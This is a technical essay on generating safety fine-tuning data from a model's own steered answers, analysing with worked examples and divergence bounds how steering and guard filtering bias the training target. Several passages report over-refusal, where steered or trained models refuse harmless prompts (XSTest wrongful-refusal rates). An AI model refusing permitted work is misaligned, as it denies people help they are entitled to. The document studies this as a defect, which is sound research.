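# When steered proposals bias the training target in self-generated safety data

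## How a model generates its own safety training data

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It requires harmful prompts paired with acceptable answers, which people, a larger model, or the model in training can write. A model that needs safety training often answers harmful prompts badly, so when developers use its own answers, they steer it towards safe ones while it writes, discard any that are still unsafe, and train it on the rest without the steering. But steering may also change which kind of safe answer the model gives. If that change remains after filtering, the model learns something different from what it would have learned from its unsteered safe answers.

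*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. For a prompt x, the model assigns every possible answer y a probability p(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Each generated answer is one random draw from this distribution. Sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, count as part of p. There are too many possible answers to list, but a developer can compute the probability of any one of them by running the model over it.

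Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that the example answers become more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the effect as imitation of target responses. More precisely, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) state in *Retaining by Doing* that minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the same as minimising a distance between the distribution behind the examples and the model's own. The model therefore learns the proportions of the examples as well as their content. If 80% of the example refusals are one sentence long, a model that fits the data well will give one-sentence refusals about 80% of the time. So the mix of accepted answers matters even when all of them are safe.

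The filter is usually a safety guard, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and accepts or rejects the answer. S is the set of accepted answers, so its contents depend on what the guard checks for. A garbled non-answer will pass a guard that checks for unsafe content but may fail one that checks for refusals.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its own safety training data. If a prompt asks for help writing a phishing email, for example, the developers put two sentences in front of it: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model then writes one answer, typically some reasoning followed by a refusal. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety guard from Meta, classifies the answer, and the developers discard it if the guard labels it unsafe. Otherwise, they store it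 with the original request, without the two added sentences. Finally, they fine-tune the model on many such pairs, mixed with filtered answers that the model wrote to harmless prompts without steering. The trained model should refuse the phishing request without the added sentences, and Lee and colleagues report large safety gains.

Steering makes the guard less likely to reject a model's answers. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the guard rejected 4.84% of the smallest model's (0.6 billion parameters) steered answers to harmful prompts and 0.16% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. The same guard judged 68.44% and 35.05% of these models' unsteered answers harmful on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts differ, but the gap is large.

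The alternative is to sample from the unsteered model until an answer passes. If the acceptance rate for a prompt is α, each accepted answer takes 1/α draws on average, or ten draws at α = 0.1 and a thousand at α = 0.001. For a reasoning model, each draw can run to thousands of tokens.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) adapted the recipe to political persuasion and kept only refusals. The untrained Qwen3-8B refused 9.47% of the target prompts, which suggests about eleven draws per refusal. That estimate is too low because refusal rates vary across prompts. If half of a set has α = 0.5 and half has α = 0.01, the average rate of about 0.26 suggests four draws per refusal, but the true average is 51. With steering, a single attempt produced an accepted refusal for about 80% of the training prompts, and retries with progressively stronger steering left 0.20%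 without one.

The same problem arises outside safety. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers any yes-or-no constraint on text. Its ideal, the "gold distribution", is the original model restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint. Plain rejection sampling gives exactly that distribution but takes too many samples when the constraint is hard to meet. The paper proposes sampling from a different model, called the proposal, that satisfies the constraint more often, and then applying rejection to its samples. Steering a model is a way to get such a proposal that takes little compute.

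### Prompt steering and activation steering

The two added sentences are an example of prompt steering. Activation steering leaves the prompt as it is and changes the computation. At each layer a language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its activation h. The developer replaces h with

h′ = h + λr

where r is a "refusal direction" and λ sets the strength. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe the usual way to find r. Run the model on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers, record the activations at the last token, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. A few hundred prompts are enough. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, and the steered model then refused both sorts.

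Refusing harmless requests is a serious defect in a deployed model, but it matters less in a data pipeline, where developers can limit steering to prompts they have already labelled harmful. The bigger concern for training data is how steering changes which acceptable answers the model tends to produce.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven refusal directions from different kinds of request, such as dangerous ones, incomplete ones and ones beyond the model's abilities, and found them clearly distinct. Steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts similarly, but the refusals differed in style. Some cited policy, some asked for missing context, and some softly deflected. A guard that checks only for unsafe content could pass all of these, so two steered models can have the same acceptance rate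 but produce quite different training data.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that stronger activation steering made answers less diverse. They steered towards bad behaviour, such as toxicity and sycophancy, to generate training examples for detectors, so the result may not carry over to refusals, though it would be surprising if it didn't. Only 41 of their 136 configurations produced a better detector than prompted data did, so activation steering was not a reliable improvement on prompting.

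### Why not use a larger teacher?

Many earlier methods use a larger, well-behaved model to write the refusals. The main objection is that training on these refusals can cause forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning something new.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned many models and found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's distribution had moved on the new task, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (defined below). A simple curve in that quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. A teacher may write answers that the student almost never would, and fitting those answers requires a large shift in the student's distribution.

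Chen and colleagues compared the two sources of data by training models of up to 8 billion parameters on correct answers written either by a 70-billion-parameter teacher or by the model itself. The teacher's data could improve instruction following more, but it did more damage to other abilities. However, self-generated data written once, by the initial model, still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Generating fresh data at the start of each epoch (each pass through the training prompts) helped substantially, but the pipeline above generates its data only once.

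A more capable teacher is not necessarily a safer choice. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with one of two teachers, either the stronger Qwen3-8B or a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B scored higher than the other teacher on general tasks outside mathematics, 51.37% against 50.06%. Yet its student fell from 49.82% to 47.13% on those tasks, while the other student fell only to 49.59%. The teachers scored text that the student had written, so the experiment tests the effect of unfamiliar preferences more than that of unfamiliar prose.

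There is less evidence from safety training itself. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced an external model's answers to harmless prompts with the model's own, wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, fell from 15.20% to 5.20%. The new answers had also passed a check that the old ones had not, so the change of source may not explain the whole drop.

I think the argument for self-generated data is good only insofar as the data stays close to what the unsteered model would produce, and steering reduces that closeness.

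*Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "All of this is a case for staying close to the unsteered model, and steering gives up some of that closeness."*

### Notation, and three ways to measure a difference

Fix one prompt. The unsteered model's distribution over answers is p. The steered model's is q, the *proposal distribution*, from which the candidate answers actually come. Their acceptance rates, α_p and α_q, are the total probabilities they give to S. Restricting each to S and rescaling gives

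p+(y) = p(y) / α_p and q+(y) = q(y) / α_q, for y in S, and zero elsewhere.

These are the *native accepted distribution* and the *steered accepted distribution*. Rescaling keeps relative odds, so if p makes one accepted refusal three times as likely as another, p+ does too. The *training target* is the distribution the model learns to imitate from the accepted data, and in the pipeline above it is q+. The *steering ratio* w(y) = q(y) / p(y) measures how much steering raised or lowered the probability of answer y.

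Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three answers to the phishing request exist.

| Answer | p | q | w | p+ | q+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the email | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.05 | 0.72 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Refusal with reasons | 0.05 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Steering raises the acceptance rate from 0.1 to 0.9. It also changes the split between the two refusals from even to four to one, and the guard does not correct this.

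**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the probability has to move to turn one into the other.

**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence**, KL(q+‖p+), is the average of log(q+/p+) over draws from q+. Here it is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 ≈ 0.19, using natural logarithms. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(p+‖q+) is about 0.22.

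The **chi-square divergence** of q+ from p+ is the sum of (q+ − p+)²/p+, which here is 0.09/0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.36. It equals the *distortion* V, the variance of w under p+ divided by the square of w's mean.

Chi-square is most sensitive to changes in the frequency of answers that were rare before steering. If steering raises one kind of refusal from 1% to 21% of accepted answers, total variation is 0.2, but chi-square is about 4.

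### What "unbiased" means

Accepted data are unbiased, in the sense that matters for this question, when their distribution is p+. The reason for choosing p+ is that it changes the model least. Lee and colleagues prove that for any distribution r confined to accepted answers,

KL(r‖p) = −log α_p + KL(r‖p+).

The proof substitutes α_p times p+ for p, since the two are equal inside S. The first term is the same for every r, so only r = p+ minimizes the total. In the example, p+ is 2.30 from p, and q+ is 0.19 farther from p than that.

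Connecting this to the work on forgetting raises a problem, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence in the other order, from the original model to the trained one. In that order, any target that rules out unsafe answers entirely is infinitely far from a p that sometimes gives them. A derivation in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) avoids this by fixing the total probability that the trained model gives to S. Among models with that total, the closest to the original keeps p's proportions both inside and outside S. So p+ is the natural reference in either order.

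The best behaviour to teach is not necessarily p+. If a model complies nine times in ten, the tenth of its responses that pass the guard may include evasions, misread requests and failed attempts to help that the guard classified as safe. A developer might well prefer refusals that give reasons and steer towards them, and Li and colleagues deliberately train towards a steered model. Such data are biased relative to p+, but they may still produce a better assistant than unbiased data would.

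## The exact condition under which filtering cancels steering

Whether steering has moved the accepted data away from p+ depends only on the values that the steering ratio w takes on accepted answers. For an answer y in S that the unsteered model could give, divide one accepted distribution by the other:

q+(y) / p+(y) = (q(y) / α_q) / (p(y) / α_p) = w(y) / m, where m = α_q / α_p.

Filtering cancels steering exactly when w is constant on S. The factor m by which steering raised the acceptance rate is the same for every answer. If w is also the same for every accepted answer, then q+ is a fixed multiple of p+. Both sum to one, so they are equal. Conversely, if q+ equals p+, then w(y) = m for every accepted y.

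V measures the departure from that condition. Averaging w/m over p+ gives the total of q+, which is 1, so w has mean m under p+, and

V = Σ p+(y) (w(y)/m − 1)².

This is zero only if w = m at every answer that p+ can produce. (If the steered model gives an accepted answer that the unsteered model never could, w is infinite there and so is V.)

The condition puts no demand on the rejected answers. Steering can rearrange those in any way without affecting the training data.

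An earlier version of *THINKSAFE* assumed that the condition holds. Its "refusal tilt" assumption was that the added instruction changes the probability of safe answers relative to unsafe ones but preserves the proportions within each group. Lee and colleagues concluded that refusal steering leaves the accepted distribution unchanged. That conclusion follows, but it needs only the assumption about safe answers, which is already the invariance condition. The current version bounds the distortion instead.

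A constant w is a hard condition for a language model to meet. Because w is a product of per-token ratios, small changes compound. If steering makes each token of a 500-token refusal 1% more likely, w for that refusal is about 145. The condition requires w to be the same for a ten-word refusal and for one preceded by a page of reasoning. Sampling settings can make this harder. Lee and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6, which raises the odds between any two candidate tokens to the power 1/0.6. If steering doubles the raw odds of one token over another, it multiplies the sampled odds by about 3.2.

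### One model under two kinds of steering

Suppose the phishing request now has four possible answers. The unsteered model complies with probability 0.90, refuses curtly with probability 0.02, refuses with reasons with probability 0.06, and redirects helpfully (say, by explaining how to recognise a phishing email) with probability 0.02. The guard accepts the last three, so α_p = 0.1. Steering A raises the probabilities of all three by the same factor, while steering B favours the curt refusal.

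| Answer | p | p+ | q, steering A | w, steering A | q, steering B | w, steering B | q+, steering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Refuses curtly | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 9.5 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Refuses with reasons | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 9.5 | 0.285 | 4.75 | 0.3 |
| Redirects | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 9.5 | 0.095 | 4.75 | 0.1 |

Both kinds of steering accept 95% of answers, so m = 9.5 for each, and both cut the average number of draws per accepted answer from 10 to about 1.05. Under steering A, w equals m on all three accepted answers, so q+ = p+ and the data are exactly what rejection sampling from the unsteered model would have produced. Under steering B, w/m is 3 for the curt refusal and 0.5 for the other two, and

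V = 0.2 × (3 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

With steering B, about 600 of a thousand accepted answers are curt refusals, compared with 200 for the unsteered model. KL(q+‖p+) is 0.38 and the total variation distance is 0.4.

Distortion depends on the filter as well as the steering. Suppose a stricter guard also rejects curt refusals. The two remaining answers both have w = 4.75, so V falls to zero under steering B, and q+ and p+ are both split three to one between reasons and redirection. The developer needs more samples for each accepted answer, since the acceptance rate drops from 0.95 to 0.38. The target also changes, because the new p+ contains no curt refusals.

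Each row of the table stands for a huge number of different texts, so a V computed from the rows can be too low but never too high. By the law of total variance, the V of the individual texts equals the V of the rows plus a term for the variation of w within each row. Steering A might keep the share of reasoned refusals at 60% while making nearly all of them cite the law. The table would still give V = 0, but a model trained on the data would learn to cite the law.

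### Acceptance and distortion

Since steering A and steering B have the same acceptance rate, that rate cannot reveal which one a developer has. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* has an identity that separates the two quantities. In the notation used here,

KL(p+‖q) = KL(p+‖q+) − log α_q.

The identity holds because q equals α_q times q+ inside S. The term −log α_q measures how inefficient the sampling is, and KL(p+‖q+) measures the distortion that remains after filtering. These terms are 0.05 and 0 under steering A, and 0.05 and 0.33 under steering B. The paper uses the identity to argue for training a proposal that makes the left-hand side small. Neither term on the right can be negative, so a small total guarantees both good acceptance and little distortion, whereas a high acceptance rate alone guarantees only that −log α_q is small.

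In a rather extreme example from the same paper, the language model Gemma-2B wrote 30-token texts, and a filter accepted those that contained the word "amazing". About 0.23% of texts did so unprompted. The researchers built a sampler that let the model write 29 tokens freely and, if the word had not yet appeared, forced it in as the thirtieth. Every text passed the filter, but KL(p+‖q+) was 6.06 because nearly every text ended in "amazing", whereas the word could appear almost anywhere in the naturally accepted texts. The researchers also trained a proposal to approximate p+. Its texts passed less than half the time, but KL(p+‖q+) after filtering was only 0.633.

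Steering by prompt had the opposite effect in that experiment. Asking for the word made it appear early, and the accepted texts were more alike than natural ones. The filter checked only whether the word was present, so it could not correct either problem.

### How far the accepted data can move

The case for p+ as the reference rests on Lee and colleagues' identity for any distribution r confined to accepted answers:

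KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖p+) − log α_p.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves independently that p+ is the closest such distribution to p, and *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves it for generative models of continuous data. (The printed proof there loses the minus sign and the logarithm from the constant. The constant doesn't depend on r, so the minimiser is still right.)

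For steering B, KL(q+‖p) is 2.30 + 0.38 = 2.68. The 2.30 comes from removing a behaviour that the model shows nine times in ten, so it would be there for any fully safe dataset, and steering adds the other 0.38.

Lee and colleagues also prove a version of the result relative to the source, meaning whichever model wrote the answers. Among all distributions that contain no rejected answers, the filtered one is the closest to the source in chi-square divergence, at a distance of (1 − α)/α, where α is the source's acceptance rate. Filtering is therefore the most conservative way to turn a source into safe data, which is also why it doesn't repair steering. Filtering q gives the safe distribution nearest to q, which is only 0.05 away for steering B, and does nothing to bring the result closer to p.

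V limits how large steering's extra cost can be. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and

KL(q+‖p+) = Σ q+ log(q+/p+) ≤ log Σ q+ (q+/p+) = log Σ p+ (w/m)² = log(1 + V).

The last step holds because w/m has mean 1 and variance V under p+, so its mean square is 1 + V. For steering B, the bound is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the actual divergence is 0.38. The bound is looser in the earlier example of a refusal that rises from 1% to 21% of accepted answers, where it is 1.62 and the divergence is only 0.46. A small V therefore guarantees a small KL divergence, but a large V may just mean that one rare answer became much more common.

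Lee and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn a divergence into a statement about behaviour. For any score between 0 and 1, the average scores under two distributions differ by at most √(KL/2). They apply this bound to the training target and the original model, but it is uninformative on the prompts where steering matters most. On those prompts the divergence is at least −log α_p, so once the acceptance rate α_p is below about 0.135, the bound exceeds 1, the largest difference possible between the average scores.

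Comparing q+ with p+ removes the constant and gives a usable bound. For steering B, the share of accepted answers with any given property can change by at most 0.44, and the share of curt refusals changes by 0.40.

### Steered data against a teacher's data

The same identity settles when steered self-generated data are closer to the original model than a teacher's data. Write t+ for the teacher's distribution restricted to accepted answers. Both KL(q+‖p) and KL(t+‖p) contain the constant −log α_p, which cancels, so the steered data are closer exactly when KL(q+‖p+) is smaller than KL(t+‖p+). By the bound above, it is enough that

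log(1 + V) < KL(t+‖p+).

The same comparison works for a set of prompts when both sides are averaged over the set. Lee and colleagues give a sufficient condition of this kind.

The condition can fail. Take a teacher whose accepted answers are 10% curt refusals, 10% refusals with reasons and 80% redirections. Its divergence from p+ is 0.86, above 0.69, so the bound alone is enough to show that steering B's data are closer to the original model. A teacher that splits 40%, 40% and 20% has a divergence of only 0.12, and its data are closer than steering B's. Mathematically, a steered copy of the model is just another teacher. Sharing the original model's weights gives it no advantage unless V is small.

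In practice, a different model will usually word a long answer differently throughout, so its divergence will tend to be large. Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of several safety datasets under the frozen original model (perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower means more predictable). With Qwen3-1.7B, their steered data had a perplexity of 1.55, while STAR-1, a dataset of reasoning that a larger teacher wrote, had 7.35. This large gap makes it quite likely that the steered data are closer to the original model than STAR-1 is.

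A low average negative log-probability is weak evidence that V is small. As Lee and colleagues note, the average negative log-probability of a whole answer is the entropy of the data plus their KL divergence from the model. So data can score well because they are close to the model or because they are repetitive. In the four-answer example, data drawn from p+ averaged 3.25 per answer. Data consisting only of refusals with reasons averaged 2.81, which looks better, even though they have lost two of the three acceptable answers and have a V of 0.67.

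### From the training target to the trained model

So far the comparison has been between training targets, and a trained model only approximates its target. Call the trained model p_θ, and let δ = KL(q+‖p_θ) be its fitting error on a prompt. Lee and colleagues bound the trained model's unsafe rate by its fitting error, and a tight form of that link follows from the identity above with p_θ in place of p:

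δ = −log p_θ(S) + KL(q+‖p_θ+).

Here p_θ(S) is the probability that the trained model gives an acceptable answer, and p_θ+ is its distribution over those answers. Neither term can be negative, so p_θ(S) is at least e^(−δ), and the unsafe rate is at most 1 − e^(−δ). If the fitting error δ is 0.05, at most 4.9% of answers are unsafe. The bound also holds when averaged over prompts, because 1 − e^(−δ) is a concave function of δ.

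δ never quite reaches zero. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* points out that fine-tuning cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero, so every unsafe answer that was possible before training remains possible after it. The paper also proves a deeper limit. Under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, there are models and filters for which no efficient token-by-token model has exactly the distribution p+. The proof uses texts that state a logic problem and then a candidate solution, with a filter that checks the solution. A model that matched p+ would only ever begin problems that have solutions, so running it would reveal whether a problem is solvable. Safety guards are not logic checkers, but the difficulty is similar in kind, since a guard judges a complete answer and the model has to commit to its opening words first.

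The unsafe-rate bound doesn't involve p+. A model that fitted steering B's data perfectly would give no unsafe answers, but 60% of its answers would be curt refusals. Lee and colleagues cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 35.05% to 9.14% for Qwen3-8B. This is a strong safety result, but it is compatible with any value of V.

For harmless prompts, where the pipeline uses no steering, Lee and colleagues prove a companion bound. The average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most (1 − α_p) + √(δ/2), with δ now measured from the filtered unsteered answers. The first term is the share of harmless-prompt answers the guard rejects, which was 0.74% for Qwen3-8B and 11.01% for the smallest DeepSeek model they tested. The second term is harder to control. To guarantee that Qwen3-8B's score moves by no more than five percentage points, δ would have to be below about 0.004 for entire answers,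 including the reasoning. They say they have not shown that fine-tuning on finite data achieves a small fitting error.

### Answers that steering removes

V averages over p+, so it is sensitive to answers that steering has inflated and rather insensitive to answers that it has suppressed. Suppose that steering C eliminates the redirecting answer and scales up the two refusals equally, so that q+ = (0.25, 0.75, 0). Then

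V = 0.8 × (1.25 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0 − 1)² = 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

Steering C's V is a quarter of steering B's, although steering C removes a fifth of the native accepted answers. An answer that disappears has w/m = 0 and contributes only its own share of p+ to V, while an inflated answer can contribute any amount. In general, removing a fraction ε of p+ and scaling the rest equally gives V = ε/(1 − ε), so losing a kind of answer that made up 1% of p+ gives a V of only about 0.01. The log(1 + V) bound does not help, since it is exact here, with both sides equal to log 1.25 ≈ 0.22.

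Reweighting can undo steering B but not steering C. Correction weights are proportional to 1/w, so under steering B each refusal with reasons and each redirection counts six times as much as a curt refusal. Multiplying q+ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by 1, 6 and 6 and rescaling gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which is exactly p+. Under steering C, the two surviving answers have equal weights, and the redirection never appears in the data, so no reweighting can restore it.

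Divergences in the other direction reflect this. KL(p+‖q+) is 0.33 for steering B and infinite for steering C. The chi-square divergence of p+ from q+, which governs the effective sample size of reweighted data, is 0.67 for steering B and infinite for steering C. So V is the right measure of how far uncorrected data have moved, and the reversed divergences are the ones to check before relying on a correction.

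The directions also differ for answers that steering adds. If the steered model can give an accepted answer that the unsteered model never gives, V is infinite. The repair is still trivial, because the correction weight for that answer is zero and the developer can discard it.

Common sampling settings remove some tokens outright, even though a language model gives every token some probability. With the Qwen3 models, Lee and colleagues used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. At each step, top-k keeps only the 20 most probable tokens, and top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. Suppose that a redirecting answer opens with a word that ranks tenth without the added instruction and twenty-fifth with it. The instruction then makes that opening impossible, although the unsteered sampler could still produce it if the word also falls within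 the top-p set. For the DeepSeek models, they lifted the top-k limit but kept top-p.

For a finite dataset, nearly removing a type of answer is almost as bad as removing it completely. If steering C left redirections at 0.1% of accepted answers, all the divergences would be finite and V would still be about 0.25. But 500 accepted answers would contain only 0.5 redirections on average, and any that did appear would need about 250 times the weight of a refusal.

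### Which answers should gain from an instruction

For prompt steering there is a way to guess where w will be large without computing it. Let I be the added instruction, so that q(y) = p(y | I, x). If all of the model's probabilities came from one joint distribution over instructions and answers, Bayes' rule would give

w(y) = p(y | I, x) / p(y | x) = p(I | y, x) / p(I | x).

Because the denominator does not depend on the answer, w is proportional to how well an answer predicts the instruction, and the answers that best predict it gain the most.

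The instruction in *THINKSAFE* tells the model to refuse. A flat refusal is what one would expect after such an instruction. A helpful message about recognising phishing emails is weaker evidence of the instruction, because a cautious model might well write that message without it. On this reading, steering should favour plain refusals over redirections, somewhat as steering B does. Lee and colleagues also tried an instruction to give "a reasoned refusal", which ought to favour refusals with reasons.

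The invariance condition holds, and V is zero, when, once we know that an answer is acceptable, its details carry no further evidence about the instruction. An instruction to write something the guard will accept should come closer to meeting this condition than an instruction to refuse.

The Bayesian reading has solid support in a narrower setting than this one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) constructs a simple pretraining distribution in which a hidden concept lies behind each text. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept that the examples in a prompt share. The paper proves that the model's predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided each example's signal about the concept outweighs the error caused by prompts differing from the training text. Experiments on its GINC dataset showed that the concept structure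 was crucial for in-context learning. These results concern lists of examples, though, and a refusal instruction is a different kind of prompt.

If hidden concepts did account for a model's answers, and the instruction affected an answer only through them, w would take the form

w(y) = Σ p(θ | y, x) × p(θ | I, x) / p(θ | x), summed over concepts θ.

An answer becomes more probable to the extent that it is typical of concepts the instruction has made more probable. If curt and reasoned refusals belong to different concepts, we have no reason to expect an instruction to raise the probability of both by the same factor.

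*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies this view to safety prompts. It explicitly assumes the mixture of concepts, and its theorem that the model "implicitly computes the posterior" follows from this assumption by Bayes' rule. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to think that a deployed model behaves this way.

Bayes' rule requires p(y | x) to be the average of p(y | I, x) over every instruction that might have come before the request, weighted by how likely each one is. A deployed model may not satisfy this, because it computes p(y | x) directly from a prompt with no instruction in it, and nothing in its training forces the result to match the average. Fine-tuning on how to respond to instructions could easily increase the difference.

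Interpreting w as a likelihood also can't be disproved with a single instruction, because any w with a finite maximum is proportional to some set of probabilities between 0 and 1. The interpretation could be tested by separately measuring how well each accepted answer predicts the instruction, for example by having the model score the instruction after reading the answer, and comparing the results with w. Activation steering adds no instruction to predict, so w has to be calculated directly from the two models' probabilities.

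## How filtering changes which prompts appear in the data

A fine-tuning dataset covers thousands of prompts, and filtering affects how often each one appears. The prompts may therefore appear in the wrong proportions, even without steering. This is a separate problem from the answers to a prompt following q+ instead of p+, which may also occur.

Suppose a developer draws prompts from a distribution μ, samples one unsteered answer to each, and keeps every answer that passes. Since p equals α times p+ on accepted answers, the probability that a draw adds the pair (x, y) to the dataset is

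μ(x) × α(x) × p+(y | x).

The answers to each prompt follow p+ exactly, but filtering weights each prompt x by α(x). Sampling k answers per prompt and keeping all that pass doesn't remove this weighting, because the expected number of accepted answers is kα(x). With steering, the same formula holds with α_q and q+ in place of α and p+.

A stricter rule samples five answers and keeps one of them, chosen at random, only if all five pass. The draws are independent, so the kept answer still follows p+, but the prompt's weight is now α⁵.

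An easy prompt might have an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a hard one 0.1, with both equally common before filtering. Steering might raise these rates to 0.99 and 0.95.

| Rule | Weight of a prompt | Easy to hard, unsteered | Easy to hard, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, keep it if it passes | α | 9 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| Five draws, keep one if all pass | α⁵ | 59,049 to 1 | 1.23 to 1 |
| Five draws, keep one if any pass | 1 − (1 − α)⁵ | 2.4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
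| Draw until one passes | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Without steering, the all-five rule removes the hard prompt from the data almost entirely. With steering, the first two rules both give a nearly even mix of easy and hard prompts. Drawing answers until one passes gives an even mix without steering, but takes an average of 1.1 draws for the easy prompt and 10 for the hard one.

The two biases add up exactly in KL divergence. If ν is the mix of prompts in the dataset, its divergence from a dataset with prompt mix μ and native accepted answers is

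KL(ν‖μ) + the average of KL(q+‖p+) over ν.

For the two prompts, the first term is 0.37 with unsteered single draws and 0.69 with the unsteered all-five rule. Steering reduces it to below 0.01 under either rule but makes the second term positive. If steering distorted both prompts' answers as much as steering B did in the four-answer example, the second term would be 0.38. By this measure, steered single draws would be about as far from the ideal as unsteered single draws, and much closer to it than the unsteered all-five rule.

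### The all-five rule

The all-five rule comes from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and benign prompts, some plain and some written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into complying). R1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, wrote five answers to each, and Llama-Guard checked them. The final dataset had 40,000 prompts. Each of the four categories started with 12,500, and 11,056 plain benign prompts remained but only 8,591 plain harmful ones. (The round total suggests some trimming as well, so the filter may not account for the whole loss.)

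The all-five rule also changes the mix of harmful prompts. In a separate evaluation, R1-70B answered 50 WildJailbreak jailbreak prompts five times each. The guard judged 71.6% of the answers safe, and all five answers were safe for 26 prompts (52.0%). If every prompt had an acceptance rate of 0.716, all five answers would pass for only about 19% of prompts, so the rates must vary a lot between prompts. The other 24 prompts had 120 answers, and the rule would discard all of them, including the 49 that were safe.

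A reasonable argument for the all-five rule is that guards make mistakes. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, Llama-Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of the answers. Suppose a guard passes every safe answer and a tenth of unsafe ones, and the model answers the easy prompt safely 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Then 47% of the accepted answers to the hard prompt are unsafe. If we draw answers to each prompt until one passes, 24% of the answers in the dataset are unsafe, compared with 9% for single draws and about 1% for the all-five rule.

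The all-five rule achieves this only by leaving out the hard prompt, since the accepted answers to each prompt are no cleaner than before. Steering can give clean data for both prompts, an advantage over patient rejection sampling that is unrelated to compute. If steering raises the true rates of safe answers to 99% and 95%, drawing until one passes leaves about 0.3% of accepted answers unsafe.

### ThinkSafe's unsteered baseline

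To test whether steering matters, Lee and colleagues also trained models on answers that the models had written without the added instruction, filtered by the all-five rule. Their safety average is the mean of the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the rate of wrongful refusals on XSTest, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B it was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the unsteered data, and 4.5% after training on the steered data.

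The steered and unsteered datasets differ in their prompts as well as their answers, so comparing them doesn't show that the model's native accepted answers cannot teach it safety. With steering, the guard rejected almost none of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts, so the mix of those prompts hardly changed. Without steering, filtering weights each prompt by α⁵, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, "strongly favors prompts the model already handles safely".

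The divergence of p+ from the original model is −log α_p, which is 0.11 for the easy prompt and 2.30 for the hard one, so the model can learn little from the easy prompt. Averaged over the dataset, the divergence is 0.11 under the all-five rule, 0.33 with single draws, and 1.20 when the developer draws until an answer passes. A model trained on the all-five data would therefore change little, even if p+ were the ideal target for every prompt. This could explain why the baseline ended up close to the untrained model, though not why it was slightly worse.

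The experiment is good evidence against the unsteered all-five pipeline but almost no evidence about whether p+ or q+ is the better target. Lee and colleagues took the prompts from the SafeChain dataset, so R1-70B had already given five accepted answers to each one. Both the steered and the unsteered data therefore probably contain too few of the hardest prompts.

Training on the same prompts can give very different results depending on which model wrote the answers. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter R1 model on their 40,000 prompts paired with answers from GPT-3.5. Its rate of safe answers on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 95.2%, compared with 53.4% after training on R1-70B's answers to the same prompts. The GPT-3.5 answers also cut its score on a coding benchmark from 39.3% to 14.5%, while R1-70B's left it at 39.6%. Training on prompts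 that pass one model's all-five filter can evidently still make another model much safer. But both sets of answers came from models other than the one being trained, so this comparison doesn't test p+ against q+ either.

A matched comparison would use the same prompts, guard, number of accepted answers per prompt and amount of training for both datasets. For the unsteered dataset, the developer would draw answers to each prompt until one passed the guard, up to a cap, and remove from both datasets any prompt that reached the cap without a pass. With a cap of 100 draws, about 63% of prompts with an acceptance rate of 0.01 would yield an answer. The prompts kept would be easier on average, but equally so in both datasets.

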